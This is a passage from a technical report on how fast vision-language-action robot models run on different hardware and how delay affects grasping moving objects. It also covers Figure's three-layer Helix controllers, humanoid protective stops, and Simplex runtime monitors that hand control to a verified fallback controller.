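| B100 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 314 | 440 |

These rates are upper limits. Ma and colleagues' software reaches 73 to 83% of the predicted speed on the RTX 4090. If other chips reached the same percentage, Thor would run π0 at about 14 to 16 Hz and the B100 at 230 to 260 Hz.

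Memory bandwidth limits the speed of action generation on all the hardware that Jiang and colleagues studied. The action expert processes only about 50 tokens at a time, compared with hundreds for the vision and language parts, so it does little arithmetic for each weight it loads. Its weights occupy 585 megabytes. Thor reads 270 gigabytes per second, so reading the weights ten times takes 21.7 ms, most of the 26.2 ms in the table. On most GPUs, computing speed limits how fast the vision and language parts run, but Thor's memory is so slow that it limits these parts as well.

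A chip with the action expert's weights built in, as the HC1 has a language model's, would remove most of this reading. Even if action generation took no time, though, Thor would still need 26.4 ms for the other parts, so its rate would only double. That would be enough for a 30 Hz camera, but with the sensing and motor delays of the arm that Yang and colleagues measured, total reaction time would fall by only 9%, from 291 to 264 ms.

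Retraining could give much of the same gain without a new chip. Wu and colleagues cut the number of passes from ten to two, with a small loss in task performance. If the time per pass stayed the same, this would reduce action generation on Thor to 5.2 ms and raise the overall rate to about 32 Hz.

Measurements support the estimate for Thor. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open VLAs on Thor and on an AMD processor, dividing each inference into seven stages. One model could generate actions in two ways, which made 19 configurations. On Thor, action generation took longer than any other stage in 14 of them. Total times ranged from 77 ms to 6.3 seconds, and parameter count explained only 9% of the variation. The slowest model, which generates its actions as text, one token at a time, took 53 times as long as GR00T N1.7, an NVIDIA model of similar size that uses a few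 refinement passes.

Xu and colleagues also optimised π0.5, the successor to π0, using better software and weights stored in 4 or 8 bits. Its inference time on Thor fell from 318 to 44 ms. Of the 44 ms, the vision encoder took 5.7 ms, the language model 15.2 ms and ten action passes 19.2 ms. Removing the action passes would raise the rate from about 23 to 40 Hz, a factor of 1.8, which is close to the doubling in the calculation. The test used two images and shorter chunks, so the two results are not exactly comparable.

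After optimisation, the bottleneck for GR00T N1.7 moved from the GPU to the CPU, where preparing the images and text took 39% of the 46 ms total. A faster GPU would not shorten this step.

### On the robot or on a server

A robot can also send its images to a faster computer. Jiang and colleagues calculated the total delay for π0, including the network but not the camera or motors:

| Computer and connection | Delay (ms) |
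|---|---|
| Jetson Thor on the robot | 52.6 |
| B100 nearby, fast Ethernet | 3.3 |
| B100 nearby, Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 |
| B100 nearby, 5G | 27.8 |
| B100 nearby, 4G | 73.0 |
| B100 in a distant data centre, 4G | 273.4 |

With a good connection, the server is much faster. It can also run larger models. A hypothetical version of π0 with 9.1 billion parameters would run at 3.9 Hz on Thor and 74 Hz on a B100, and a version with 81 billion would still reach almost 10 Hz on the B100.

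Splitting the model between the robot and a server usually makes it slower. If the server handled vision and language and the robot generated the actions, the server would have to send the robot its intermediate results for every inference, and that transfer alone would take 44 ms over Wi-Fi 7.

Over the slowest connection in the table, a robot could receive about 50 action chunks per second if it sent new images without waiting for earlier answers, but each chunk would be based on images more than a quarter of a second old.

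The calculation assumes a steady network, although rare long delays made trucks brake too late in the simulation by Sharma and colleagues. A server can give a robot a more capable model, but the robot therefore needs its own way to stop or hold its load when the connection slows down or fails.

### Viability and safety

A single learned model can run fast enough for the visual control layer. A consumer GPU can keep up with a 30 Hz camera, and an on-robot computer comes close with low-precision weights. A model like π0 is still too slow for 1 kHz joint control on any of this hardware.

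The evidence about safety is much weaker. A system with a true success rate of 74% would still catch ten pens in a row about one time in 20. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, under conditions that represent its actual use. Ma and colleagues also waited for the graphics card to warm up before each test because it ran slower at first, but a protective stop has to work from the moment the robot starts moving.

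Optimisation can also change behaviour that a developer has already tested. When Xu and colleagues compiled π0.5 twice from the same weights, the two copies sometimes gave opposite gripper commands for the same input. Repeated runs of a single copy differed only slightly. Tests of one compiled copy are therefore weaker evidence of how another will behave, and a developer who recompiles the model to save a few milliseconds would have to repeat at least some of the safety tests.

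## Robot success on moving objects as delay grows

The pen experiment used one inference delay and one kind of motion, so it could not show how a robot's success changes as inference slows down. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in simulation. It tested three VLAs on four tasks with a target moving at up to 0.2 m/s and inference delays of 0 to 250 ms. Each success rate comes from 200 attempts.

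### Four tasks with a moving target

The tasks come from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. In the release task, the robot drops a packet of cream cheese into a moving basket. In the set-down task, it places a bowl on a moving plate. In the grasping task, it lifts a bowl off a moving cabinet and puts it on a stationary plate. In the drawer task, it pulls open a drawer of the moving cabinet. The target travels at constant speed around a closed, roughly elliptical path.

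The VLAs were π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, another open model. All three had learned the tasks from demonstrations with stationary objects and succeeded in about 97% of attempts at the original static versions. The table shows some results for π0.5 when the robot stops during each inference. "Almost still" means a target speed of 1 mm/s.

| Task | Almost still, no delay | 0.1 m/s, no delay | 0.1 m/s, 100 ms delay |
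|---|---|---|---|
| Set-down | 93.5% | 71.5% | 40.5% |
| Grasping | 98.5% | 86.5% | 74.0% |

When the target was almost still, even a 200 ms delay changed success by only a few percentage points. The losses occurred mainly when the robot was grasping the moving object. Averaged over all speeds, a 200 ms delay reduced successful pickups from 85% to 73%. Once the robot held the bowl, the delay reduced task completion only from 94% to 91%.

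### Old images and pauses

Delay does harm partly by making the robot act on old images. Observation staleness is the average time between taking an image and acting on it. A plate moving at 0.1 m/s travels 2 cm during a 200 ms delay. Set-down succeeds only if the centre of the bowl ends up within about 3 cm of the centre of the plate, so this delay uses up two-thirds of the tolerance. The robot also carries out five actions per image at 20 Hz, which adds another 100 ms on average and brings the plate's movement to 3 cm. The release task allows more error because the basket's opening is 12.2 cm wide.

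The other harm comes from pauses, because a robot that stops during each inference falls behind its target. In the release task, 200 ms pauses reduced the average speed of π0.5's approach by 34%. The model moved the hand at nearly the same pace regardless of the target's speed, so it did not make up the lost time.

Wen and colleagues combine the two effects in a formula that treats delay as extra target speed:

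equivalent speed = actual speed × (1 + a × extra image age ÷ image age without delay + b × pause time ÷ moving time)

The constants a and b measure how sensitive a model is to old images and to pauses in a given task. For π0.5 in set-down, they are 0.33 and 0.32. A 100 ms delay doubles the average image age from 100 to 200 ms and adds two steps of pausing for every five actions. The factor is therefore 1 + 0.33 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.4, or about 1.46. A plate moving at 0.1 m/s becomes as difficult as one moving at 0.146 m/s without delay. For grasping, the factor is only 1.26.

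For π0.5, the formula's typical error was 5.7 percentage points at delays the researchers had not used to fit it. The formula worked less well for GR00T N1.7, partly because that model often failed when the target merely started in an unfamiliar place.

### Keeping the robot moving during inference

In synchronous execution, the robot carries out five actions, takes a new image and holds still until the next chunk arrives. In asynchronous execution, it continues with the old chunk while the model computes a new one, then skips the new actions whose time has already passed.

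Wen and colleagues tested two asynchronous schedules. Lazy execution requests a chunk as late as possible, so that it arrives just as the robot finishes its five actions. Continuous execution starts a new inference as soon as the last one ends. If the delay is L control steps of 50 ms each, the average image age is

synchronous or lazy: L + 2 steps

continuous: (3L − 1) ÷ 2 steps

The table applies these formulas to two delays. The slowest reaction time is for an event that occurs just after the robot takes an image, and it excludes camera and motor delays.

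| Inference delay and schedule | Average image age (ms) | Slowest reaction (ms) | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms, synchronous | 150 | 350 | 3.3 |
| 50 ms, lazy | 150 | 300 | 4 |
| 50 ms, continuous | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| 200 ms, synchronous | 300 | 650 | 2.2 |
| 200 ms, lazy | 300 | 450 | 4 |
| 200 ms, continuous | 275 | 400 | 5 |

In the release task, removing the pauses by switching from synchronous to lazy execution recovered most of the loss. At 0.1 m/s and 200 ms of delay, the switch raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5% to 81.5% and MolmoAct2's from 57% to 92%, even though the images were just as old on average. GR00T N1.7 gained only two percentage points.

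Setting an object down also requires newer images, which continuous execution provides when the delay is short. With continuous execution and a 50 ms delay, π0.5 succeeded in 70% of attempts with a plate moving at 0.125 m/s, compared with 51.5% for synchronous execution with no delay. At a 200 ms delay, neither asynchronous schedule consistently recovered the loss in set-down or grasping.

Asynchronous execution sometimes did worse than execution with pauses. For grasping at 0.2 m/s with a 200 ms delay, π0.5 succeeded in 32% of attempts with pauses, 24% with lazy execution and 27.5% with continuous execution. With a 250 ms delay, both asynchronous schedules reduced success in the release task from 93% to 76% when the basket was almost still. At that delay, the robot was using only the second half of each ten-action chunk.

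A software change can therefore recover part of the loss without a faster chip. It also shortens the slowest reaction, but the robot keeps moving while its images get older. With a 200 ms delay, a synchronous robot stands still for four of every nine control steps, whereas a lazy one moves the whole time using images that are 300 ms old on average. A separate protective stop would still have to react faster than any of the 200 ms schedules in the table.

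Developers often adopt asynchronous execution to get more work done. In a test on a physical robot, *SmolVLA* (2025) reports 19 completed pick-and-place cycles in a fixed time with asynchronous execution and nine with synchronous execution. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* (2025) describes the software behind this result. To avoid unnecessary inference, the server normally ignores a new image if the robot's joints have hardly moved since the last image it used. Hugging Face acknowledges that this filter does not respond to changes in the surroundings. An object or a person's hand could move into the robot's path without immediately prompting a new plan.

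A small, fast model can help when a robot's actions are based on old images. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared four ways of handling delay with SmolVLA in LIBERO. With simple asynchronous execution, success fell from about 61% to 10–12% as the delay grew to 20 control steps. The most effective method at most of the longer delays added a 32-million-parameter model that read the newest image at every step and corrected the larger model's planned action. This method still succeeded about 58% of the time at 20 steps, but needed 75% more computation per action chunk.

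Faster inference for the main model is still useful. For set-down at 0.075 m/s, the best schedule for each delay succeeded in 84.5% of attempts at the delay of an on-robot computer, 95% at that of a faster graphics card nearby, and 41.5% at that of a distant server.

### Moving faster along the same path

Even without pauses, a robot copies the pace of its demonstrations, which human operators usually perform slowly and carefully. *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) proposes PTS, a method that keeps the robot moving during inference and speeds up its motion without retraining the model.

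When a new chunk arrives, PTS calculates how much of the planned movement the robot has already covered and starts from there. It then speeds up the arm by combining planned movements so that, for example, two control steps cover three steps of the plan. The arm returns to normal speed while the gripper opens or closes. PTS also replaces the usual ten refinement passes with a single pass from a fixed starting point, which shortens inference and stops random differences between chunks from shifting the path.

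With stationary objects, PTS increased π0.5's successes per unit of time by 33% over ordinary asynchronous execution and kept the same 95% success rate. In an ablation on two groups of tasks, success fell from 93.5% to 86% without the slowdown for the gripper, and to 71% when the robot began each new chunk from its first action. An existing speed-up method designed for synchronous execution dropped from 45 successes in 50 attempts to 20 when Chen ran it asynchronously.

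PTS did no better than ordinary asynchronous execution on moving targets. At 0.06 m/s, π0.5 succeeded in 40% of attempts with synchronous execution, 48.3% with ordinary asynchronous execution and 47.5% with PTS. Each figure comes from 120 attempts, so the last two differ by one success. On tasks that involved picking up different objects, PTS had the lowest success rate of the three methods, at 37%.

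Chen tested PTS only in simulation and scored it by successful tasks per unit of time, which does not measure how hard the arm hits something. An arm moving 1.5 times as fast has 2.25 times the kinetic energy, so a developer would have to reassess any collision limits that assumed the original speed.

### Failures that remain without delay

Even with no inference delay, π0.5 succeeded only 5% to 46% of the time across the four tasks when targets moved at 0.2 m/s, compared with 93% to 98.5% when they were almost still. In the set-down task, with the plate moving at 0.1 m/s, the motion alone lowered success by 22 percentage points, and the 100 ms delay lowered it by another 31. An infinitely fast chip would remove the loss from delay, but not necessarily the loss from motion.

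Some of the first loss still comes from old images, because the robot carried out five actions per image even in the test without delay. Using a new image at every step would probably recover part of it, as the results for continuous execution suggest. But other experiments suggest that the models also lack skill. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed the scene once during a task, for example by moving the target or shifting the camera. Success fell by 11 to 25.7 percentage points across 14 models. They then varied how often four of the models received a new image, and a gap of at least 11 points remained at every setting. One model, X-VLA, did much worse with frequent updates, succeeding in 10.8% of the changed scenes with a new image every two actions and 39.2% with one every 16.

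Better prediction may help more than speed. Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Reflex*, trained a small VLA to predict features of future images as well as actions. Its success at picking a cube from a simulated conveyor belt rose from 36.8% to 62.8%, while inference took about 1 ms longer. After another improvement raised success to 71.7%, the researchers cut inference time from 125 to 65 ms, which added only 2.1 percentage points. Faster inference might have helped more if they had made that change first.

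Training on moving objects does not remove the effect of delay. In a second simulator, Wen and colleagues tested DynamicVLA, a model already trained on such objects. Its grasping success fell to 50% at a target speed of 0.08 m/s without delay, and at 0.047 m/s with a 240 ms delay and pauses.

### A check on a physical arm

Wen and colleagues also ran MolmoAct2 on an SO-101, a small open-source robot arm. A motor pulled objects along a straight 30 cm path at 0.02 or 0.05 m/s, and the researchers tested delays of 267, 367 and 467 ms. With stationary targets, the robot succeeded in all five attempts at every setting.

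The robot often failed with moving targets. When it had to grasp a small bag moving at 0.02 m/s, increasing the delay from 267 to 467 ms reduced its successes from three in five attempts to none. It did better at dropping the bag into a bowl moving at the same speed, where its successes fell from five to three.

At a speed of 0.05 m/s and a delay of 267 ms, the robot dropped the bag into the bowl in two of five attempts with synchronous execution, four of five with lazy execution and all five with continuous execution. These results agree with the simulation, but the samples are tiny. If synchronous and continuous execution were equally good, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in six.

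### Contact force and people nearby

*VLALagBench* records whether the robot completes its task, but not contact force, injury or behaviour near people. A robot could knock something over and still succeed, or fail harmlessly by placing a bowl beside the plate. A 95% success rate therefore does not imply a 5% accident rate, and a delay that barely affects success could still make collisions worse.

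*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does count collisions, including those with simulated hands holding objects. In the hardest of those tasks, π0.5 succeeded without breaking a safety rule in 51.3% of attempts and collided in 10%. But Cui and colleagues note that their simulation cannot fully capture hardware delay, real contact or unpredictable human behaviour.

*When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) tests a simulated robot under delay and measures how often it breaks either of two physical safety limits: moving another object by more than 2 cm, or pressing on anything except the target with more than 150 newtons, about the weight of 15 kg. With delays of up to 400 ms, π0.5 completed the task but broke a limit in 0.5 to 5% of attempts, depending on the conditions. The risk was concentrated where a long delay coincided with a changed scene, so testing either one alone would have missed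 it.

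## Figure's Helix 02, learned control down to the joints

In most robots that use a VLA, conventional code still runs the fastest control loop. Figure, a humanoid robot maker in San Jose, California, began using a neural network for that loop in January 2026. Its Helix 02 control system consists of three networks that run at different rates, and the fastest is also the smallest.

### From two networks to three

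The original Helix, from February 2025, controlled only the upper body. Figure's *Helix* describes two networks, each running on its own low-power GPU inside the robot. System 2 is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Seven to nine times a second, it condenses the camera images, the robot's state and the spoken or written instruction into a single vector, or list of numbers. System 1 has 80 million parameters and runs 200 times a second. It takes the latest vector and the camera images as input and outputs target positions for the wrists, fingers, torso and head.

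System 1 therefore produces about 25 outputs for each new vector, and the vector is always slightly out of date. To prepare System 1 for this, Figure built the same time gap into the training data. At its top walking speed of 1.2 m/s, the Figure 03 robot moves about 15 cm between vectors.

Helix 02 extends System 1 to the whole body and gives it more sensors, including cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips. It also adds System 0, which has 10 million parameters. System 0 takes System 1's joint targets, the state of every joint and the motion of the robot's base, and sends commands to the motors at 1 kHz.

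The table shows how much data each network has to read from memory, assuming 2 bytes per weight. The sizes of Systems 1 and 2, and System 2's rate, come from the original Helix.

| Network | Parameters | Rate (Hz) | Weights read per second (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | 7 billion | 7–9 | 98–126 |
| System 1 | 80 million | 200 | 32 |
| System 0 | 10 million | 1,000 | 20 |

Running System 2 at 1 kHz would require reading 14,000 GB per second, about 52 times the memory bandwidth of a Jetson Thor and nearly twice that of a B100. System 0 needs less than a tenth of Thor's bandwidth. Figure brought learned control to the fastest layer by training a network 700 times smaller than the language model, not by using a chip fast enough to run the large model there.

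A chip like the HC1 would also help Helix less than the chip's token rate suggests. The chip's biggest advantage is in generating text one token at a time, but System 2 passes on a vector and does not have to generate text to control the robot.

### What replaced 109,504 lines of code

According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes this as the code for balance and coordination. Conventional humanoid software has separate controllers for walking and for handling objects, with explicit rules for switching between them, so the robot walks, stops, stabilises, reaches, grasps and then walks again. The count presumably leaves out the motors' firmware and the software that carries data between the networks, since the robot still needs both.

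Figure trained System 0 to imitate people, using more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion converted to fit the robot's joints. The network practised following these movements in simulation through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. More than 200,000 simulated environments ran in parallel, with random variations in physical conditions so that the network would also work on a real robot. Even at real-time speed, that many simulations would get through 1,000 hours of motion in 18 seconds, so the amount of practice limits the network less than the range of situations in the simulation. Carnegie Mellon University and Meta have developed a comparable controller, BFM-Zero, which can run, walk and recover from falls, among other skills, according to CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently*.

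The change makes the controller harder to inspect. In hand-written code, an engineer can find, read and change the line that limits torque at the knee. System 0's behaviour depends on 10 million weights, none of which corresponds to such a rule. To correct a fault, engineers would have to retrain the network and repeat their tests.

The old code was not necessarily safer, though. Nobody can easily predict how 109,504 lines will interact in every posture, and Figure describes the handovers between conventional controllers as slow and difficult to reason about. A developer can also add a short rule that checks each of the network's motor commands against a fixed limit. That rule would be much easier to verify than the code System 0 replaced, although limiting a command could make the robot lose its balance.

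### The dishwasher demonstration

Figure's main demonstration of Helix 02 was a four-minute video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher. The robot performed 61 actions without human intervention. It carried dishes across the kitchen, closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. The video is good evidence that learned networks can coordinate walking and handling objects for several minutes.

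The video is weak evidence of reliability. The Decoder points out that Figure gave no error rates or number of attempts, that the dishes were plastic, and that it was unclear how the robot would cope with a different kitchen. If each action succeeded 99% of the time and every failure ended the task, the robot would complete all 61 actions in about 54% of attempts. At 95% per action, that falls to about 4%. The robot can recover from some mistakes, so not every failure ends the task, but at either rate Figure could get one successful video by filming enough attempts.

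### Does a faster chip make the split unnecessary?

Figure calls Helix 02 "a single neural system". That description fits the original Helix fairly well, because Figure trained its two networks together, using errors in System 1's actions to adjust the weights of both. But Figure trained the third network, System 0, separately in simulation, and each of the three runs at its own rate. Helix 02 has no hand-written balance controller, but it still divides the work by time scale, much as older robots do.

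Figure gave two reasons for the original split. Vision-language models were general but slow, while the networks that could control a robot quickly were not general. The split also let engineers improve each network separately. A faster chip could remove only the first reason.

Jiang and colleagues used VLA-Perf, their tool for estimating inference speed, to calculate what π0 would gain from a two-speed design. They capped the language model at 5 Hz and let the vision encoder and action expert use the remaining time. On Thor, one language pass takes 20.3 ms and one pass of the other parts 32.3 ms, which gives

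fast rate = (1 − 5 × 0.0203) ÷ 0.0323 = 27.8 Hz

When all parts run at the same rate, Thor reaches 19 Hz. The table compares the two designs on Thor and on a B100 near the robot.

| Hardware and connection | One speed (Hz) | Two speeds (Hz) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor on the robot | 19.0 | 27.8 | 1.46× |
| B100, wired 10-gigabit Ethernet | 301.4 | 682.4 | 2.26× |
| B100, Wi-Fi 7 | 119.7 | 152.6 | 1.28× |
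| B100, 5G | 35.9 | 38.2 | 1.06× |

With a wired connection, the faster B100 gains more from the split than Thor does. Five language passes take up about 10% of each second on Thor but 1% on the B100. The language model also accounts for a larger share of the B100's total time, so running it less often saves more.

The gain matters less on the B100, however. A one-speed π0 already runs there at 301 Hz, which is fast enough to process every frame from an ordinary camera and exceeds System 1's 200 Hz. Most of the extra passes in the two-speed design would reuse the same images. For a model of π0's size on a wired data-centre GPU, speed is no longer a good reason to separate the language model from the action model.

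A humanoid that walks around a house can't rely on a network cable, and Helix's System 2 is larger than π0, so a version of Helix that ran the whole model at one speed on an onboard computer would fall far short of 200 Hz. Developers may also use faster hardware to run a larger model. Jiang and colleagues estimate that an 81-billion-parameter model on a B100 would run only about as fast as Helix's System 2 does now. Developers would then again have a reason to split the model into fast and slow parts.

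None of these configurations reaches 1 kHz, which further strengthens the case for a separate System 0. Separate hardware also protects the timing of the faster network. In the original Helix, a slow System 2 pass leaves System 1 with an older vector but does not take processing time from it.

Jiang and colleagues approximated the two-speed design because they knew of no widely used open model with this design. They assumed that feeding new image features to the action expert adds negligible overhead, and they did not estimate whether the robot would perform its tasks any better.

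### Helix 2.5 in unfamiliar homes

Figure released Helix 2.5 on 17 September 2026. The company had Figure 03 robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots had learned these tasks elsewhere and had no training data from the 30 homes. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). An otherwise identical version without pretraining on Index, Figure's large dataset of human activity, succeeded in 9%. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports 8% for that version.

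Because the two versions had the same architecture and task data, the sixfold improvement came from pretraining, not from faster inference. Published accounts of Helix 2.5 focus on this training and the tests, so it isn't clear whether the three layers and their rates have changed.

A trial counted as a failure if a person intervened even once for safety or if the robot left the task incomplete, such as by leaving one toy on the floor, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. For assessing safety, the number of interventions per hour and what the robot was about to do each time would be more useful than the 44% failure rate.

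腾讯科技 also mentions a logistics task that Helix 02 performed autonomously for 200 hours. Even if nothing dangerous happened in that time, it would only show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in about 67 hours. Safety functions on industrial robots commonly must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The difference matters more as fleets grow. Figure says its first production line has an initial capacity of up to 12,000 robots. If 12,000 robots each worked five hours a day, even one dangerous failure per million hours would mean one about every 17 days across the fleet.

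### Balance control and protective stops

System 0 keeps the robot upright while it carries out a movement. A protective stop ends the movement when a person is too close or something has failed. System 0 receives no camera images, so it could respond to a push sensed through the joints but couldn't stop the robot for a child walking towards it. Systems 1 and 2 do receive images, but detecting a person doesn't amount to a tested function that stops the robot whenever someone comes too close.

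In its Helix 02 announcement, Figure says System 0 ensures that the robot executes every motion "smoothly, safely, and stably", but it gives no failure rate and doesn't mention protective stops, force limits or certification. The robot may well have such protections outside the learned controller. The fingertip sensors, which detect forces as small as three grams, help the robot grip delicate objects, but they don't limit how hard its elbow can hit someone. According to Fox, Figure 03 also has soft coverings, which should reduce injuries from light contact.

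Controlling a motion is separate from judging whether it is safe, so a controller that follows movements accurately will also follow dangerous ones unless something else blocks the command. Figure's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) describes an extreme example. The company trained a new model in simulation, using stunt performers' movements as a reference, to make its retired Figure 02 robots jump into molten steel. The robots carried out the jumps at a foundry in Finland. Figure intended to destroy the robots, and the controller worked as its developers intended.

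Other companies treat worst-case safety as a separate problem. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, chief executive of the humanoid maker, distinguishes a machine that is clever on average from one that is safe in the worst case. He also discusses touch sensing across the whole body, which could detect contact that fingertip sensors miss. NVIDIA, which makes many of the chips that run robot models, launched a safety system called Halos for Robotics in June (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*). *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that key safety standards lag behind the technology and that there is less research on standards than on physical safety.

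Stopping a humanoid is harder than stopping a robot arm on a bench, because a standing humanoid falls if its motors lose power. Figure 03 weighs 61 kg. At its top walking speed, it has about 44 joules of kinetic energy. If it toppled and its centre of mass dropped by 80 cm, the fall would release about 480 joules, eleven times as much. Cutting its power near a person could therefore be more dangerous than letting it keep walking.

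Agility Robotics, another humanoid maker, has demonstrated an alternative. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that the company's latest robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, but even in free fall a body needs 0.29 seconds to drop 40 cm, and a controlled descent takes longer. Reducing inference from 20 ms to 2 ms would therefore shorten such a stop by at most 6%.

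A controlled descent also requires balance. If System 0 or a similar network provides it, the protective stop depends on that network, and an assessor would have to treat the network as part of the safety function. The maker could instead build a simple, separate controller that only lowers the robot to its knees. That controller would have to take over from any posture the learned network can put the robot in, including mid-step with a 20 kg load.

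## A learned controller with a verified fallback

The Simplex architecture lets a learned controller act only while a trusted fallback, such as one that lowers a humanoid to its knees, could still take over safely. Engineers developed it in the 1990s to test new controllers safely on running systems, and researchers now use it with neural networks.

### How Simplex works

The fallback controller may do nothing more than brake, and the runtime monitor determines when it takes over.

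The monitor relies on the fallback's recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can bring the system back to safety. A state is the list of numbers that describes the system, such as its position and speed. In each control period, the monitor

1. measures the current state;
2. predicts the state that the learned controller's command would produce;
3. checks whether that state lies in the recoverable region;
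4. passes the command on if it does, and otherwise gives control to the fallback;
5. returns control to the learned controller once the state is well inside the region.

The prediction matters because one bad command can move the system from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one. The stricter condition for returning control stops the system from switching back and forth at the boundary. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the fallback and the region, but not the neural network.

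### A cart approaching a wall

Suppose a learned controller drives a cart towards a wall at 2 m/s, and the fallback can brake at 4 m/s². The cart needs this distance to stop:

speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 2² ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.5 m

It also keeps moving while the monitor detects the danger and switches controllers.

| Detection and switching time | Distance before braking (m) | Braking distance (m) | Total (m) |
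|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 20 ms | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 2 ms | 0.004 | 0.50 | 0.504 |

Cutting the monitor's delay from 200 to 20 ms lets the learned controller drive 36 cm closer to the wall, or approach the original 0.9 m limit at 2.6 m/s instead of 2 m/s. Cutting the delay tenfold again would gain less than 4 cm, because braking already takes up nearly all the distance.

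This sum does not include the learned controller's inference time. Faster inference might make the cart steer more smoothly and need the fallback less often, but the monitor would still have to intervene at the same distance. A faster chip shortens that distance only if it speeds up the monitor, for example when the monitor uses a neural network to detect the wall.

The distances in the table are for a cart whose speed stays constant during the delay. A strict design has to allow for the worst possible command, which is full acceleration towards the wall. If the cart can also accelerate at 4 m/s², it needs 1.46 m to stop with a 200 ms delay and 0.58 m with a 20 ms delay, so a slow monitor adds even more stopping distance than the table shows.

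### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built two such systems for *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). In each, a hypervisor divided one computer into two isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine ran the neural network on ordinary Linux. The other ran the monitor and the fallback and had sole control of the motors, so the network could only send it proposed commands.

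The simpler system balanced a pole on the end of a rotating arm. A network with 769 parameters proposed a motor command every 4 ms, and the monitor ran every 2 ms. The state x consists of four numbers: the angles of the arm and the pole, and how fast each is changing. From these the monitor calculated

instability index = xᵀPx

where P is a fixed four-by-four matrix that the researchers had derived from the fallback's behaviour. While the index is below 1, the fallback can recover. Once it leaves that range, the monitor switches to the fallback, and it returns control to the network when the index falls below 0.1. In one recorded test, the researchers pushed the pendulum and the network made it less stable. The fallback took over and steadied it, and the network then resumed.

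Calculating the index took at most 0.4 microseconds in 10,000 samples. The network's replies took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, so the slowest barely met the 4 ms deadline. The monitor also checks that a new command has arrived and can switch to the fallback if none has, so a late reply would not by itself be dangerous. Safety therefore depends on the timing of the monitor and the fallback, while the learned controller's worst-case latency affects how often the fallback takes over.

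Nesti and colleagues left the prediction step out of this monitor. They acknowledge that a single bad command could in theory put the pole beyond recovery. They accepted that risk because computing time was short, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their tests.

The other system was a rover that drove a 20 m course through corridors. Its monitor used a LiDAR (a laser distance sensor) and reduced each scan to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. The monitor limited the rover to 1.5 m/s in the outermost of three safety zones and to 1 m/s in the middle one. In the innermost zone, the rover stopped until a person allowed it to continue. The researchers chose the two speed limits by experiment, because the wheels slid on the floor.

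When the rover drove toward a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s, the zones stopped it before it hit. The monitor triggered a stop within 100 ms when the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover still completed the course. In the journal version, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) report no false alarms or missed obstacles. These tests show that the mechanism works, but they were too few to establish a failure rate.

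The LiDAR produced only ten scans per second, so at 3 m/s the rover travels 30 cm between scans. A faster LiDAR would shorten that distance, but a faster chip for the neural network would not.

### Several fallback controllers

If the estimate of the recoverable region is too cautious, the monitor interrupts the learned controller unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by giving a delivery robot two fallback controllers. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its path. One fallback drove at 1 m/s and could recover from more states, while the other drove at 1.5 m/s and recovered sooner on average. The learned controller could continue as long as either fallback could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the monitor could switch to the faster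 fallback once the robot was in a state from which that fallback could recover.

The researchers did most of the computation in advance. Calculating the recoverable region of one fallback took about 100 minutes on a laptop. The region depends on how sharply the path bends, so they calculated it for many ranges of curvature, and the monitor used only the ranges that applied to the path ahead. On the robot, the check took 0.028 ms on average, and the slowest of 81,749 checks took 4.13 ms, less than a tenth of the 50 ms control period.

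In simulations based on the same equations as the recoverable region, predicting one control period ahead was enough, but the physical robot needed a much longer prediction. The table shows the results with both fallbacks on circular paths, where the researchers deliberately introduced steering faults.

| Prediction (ms) | Fallback interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation (m) |
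|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 8 | 10.8 |
| 250 | 16 | 9 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 43 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 750 | 24 | 0 | 0.6 |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the time the motors take to respond, and the longer prediction made up for these errors by triggering the fallback earlier. With a 600 ms prediction, the monitor also kept the robot within 41 cm of the path in three runs when a neural network trained on human driving was in control. The check never took more than 5 ms, so faster computing would hardly reduce the safety margin, but a more accurate model of the robot could reduce it considerably.

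### Correcting an action instead of switching

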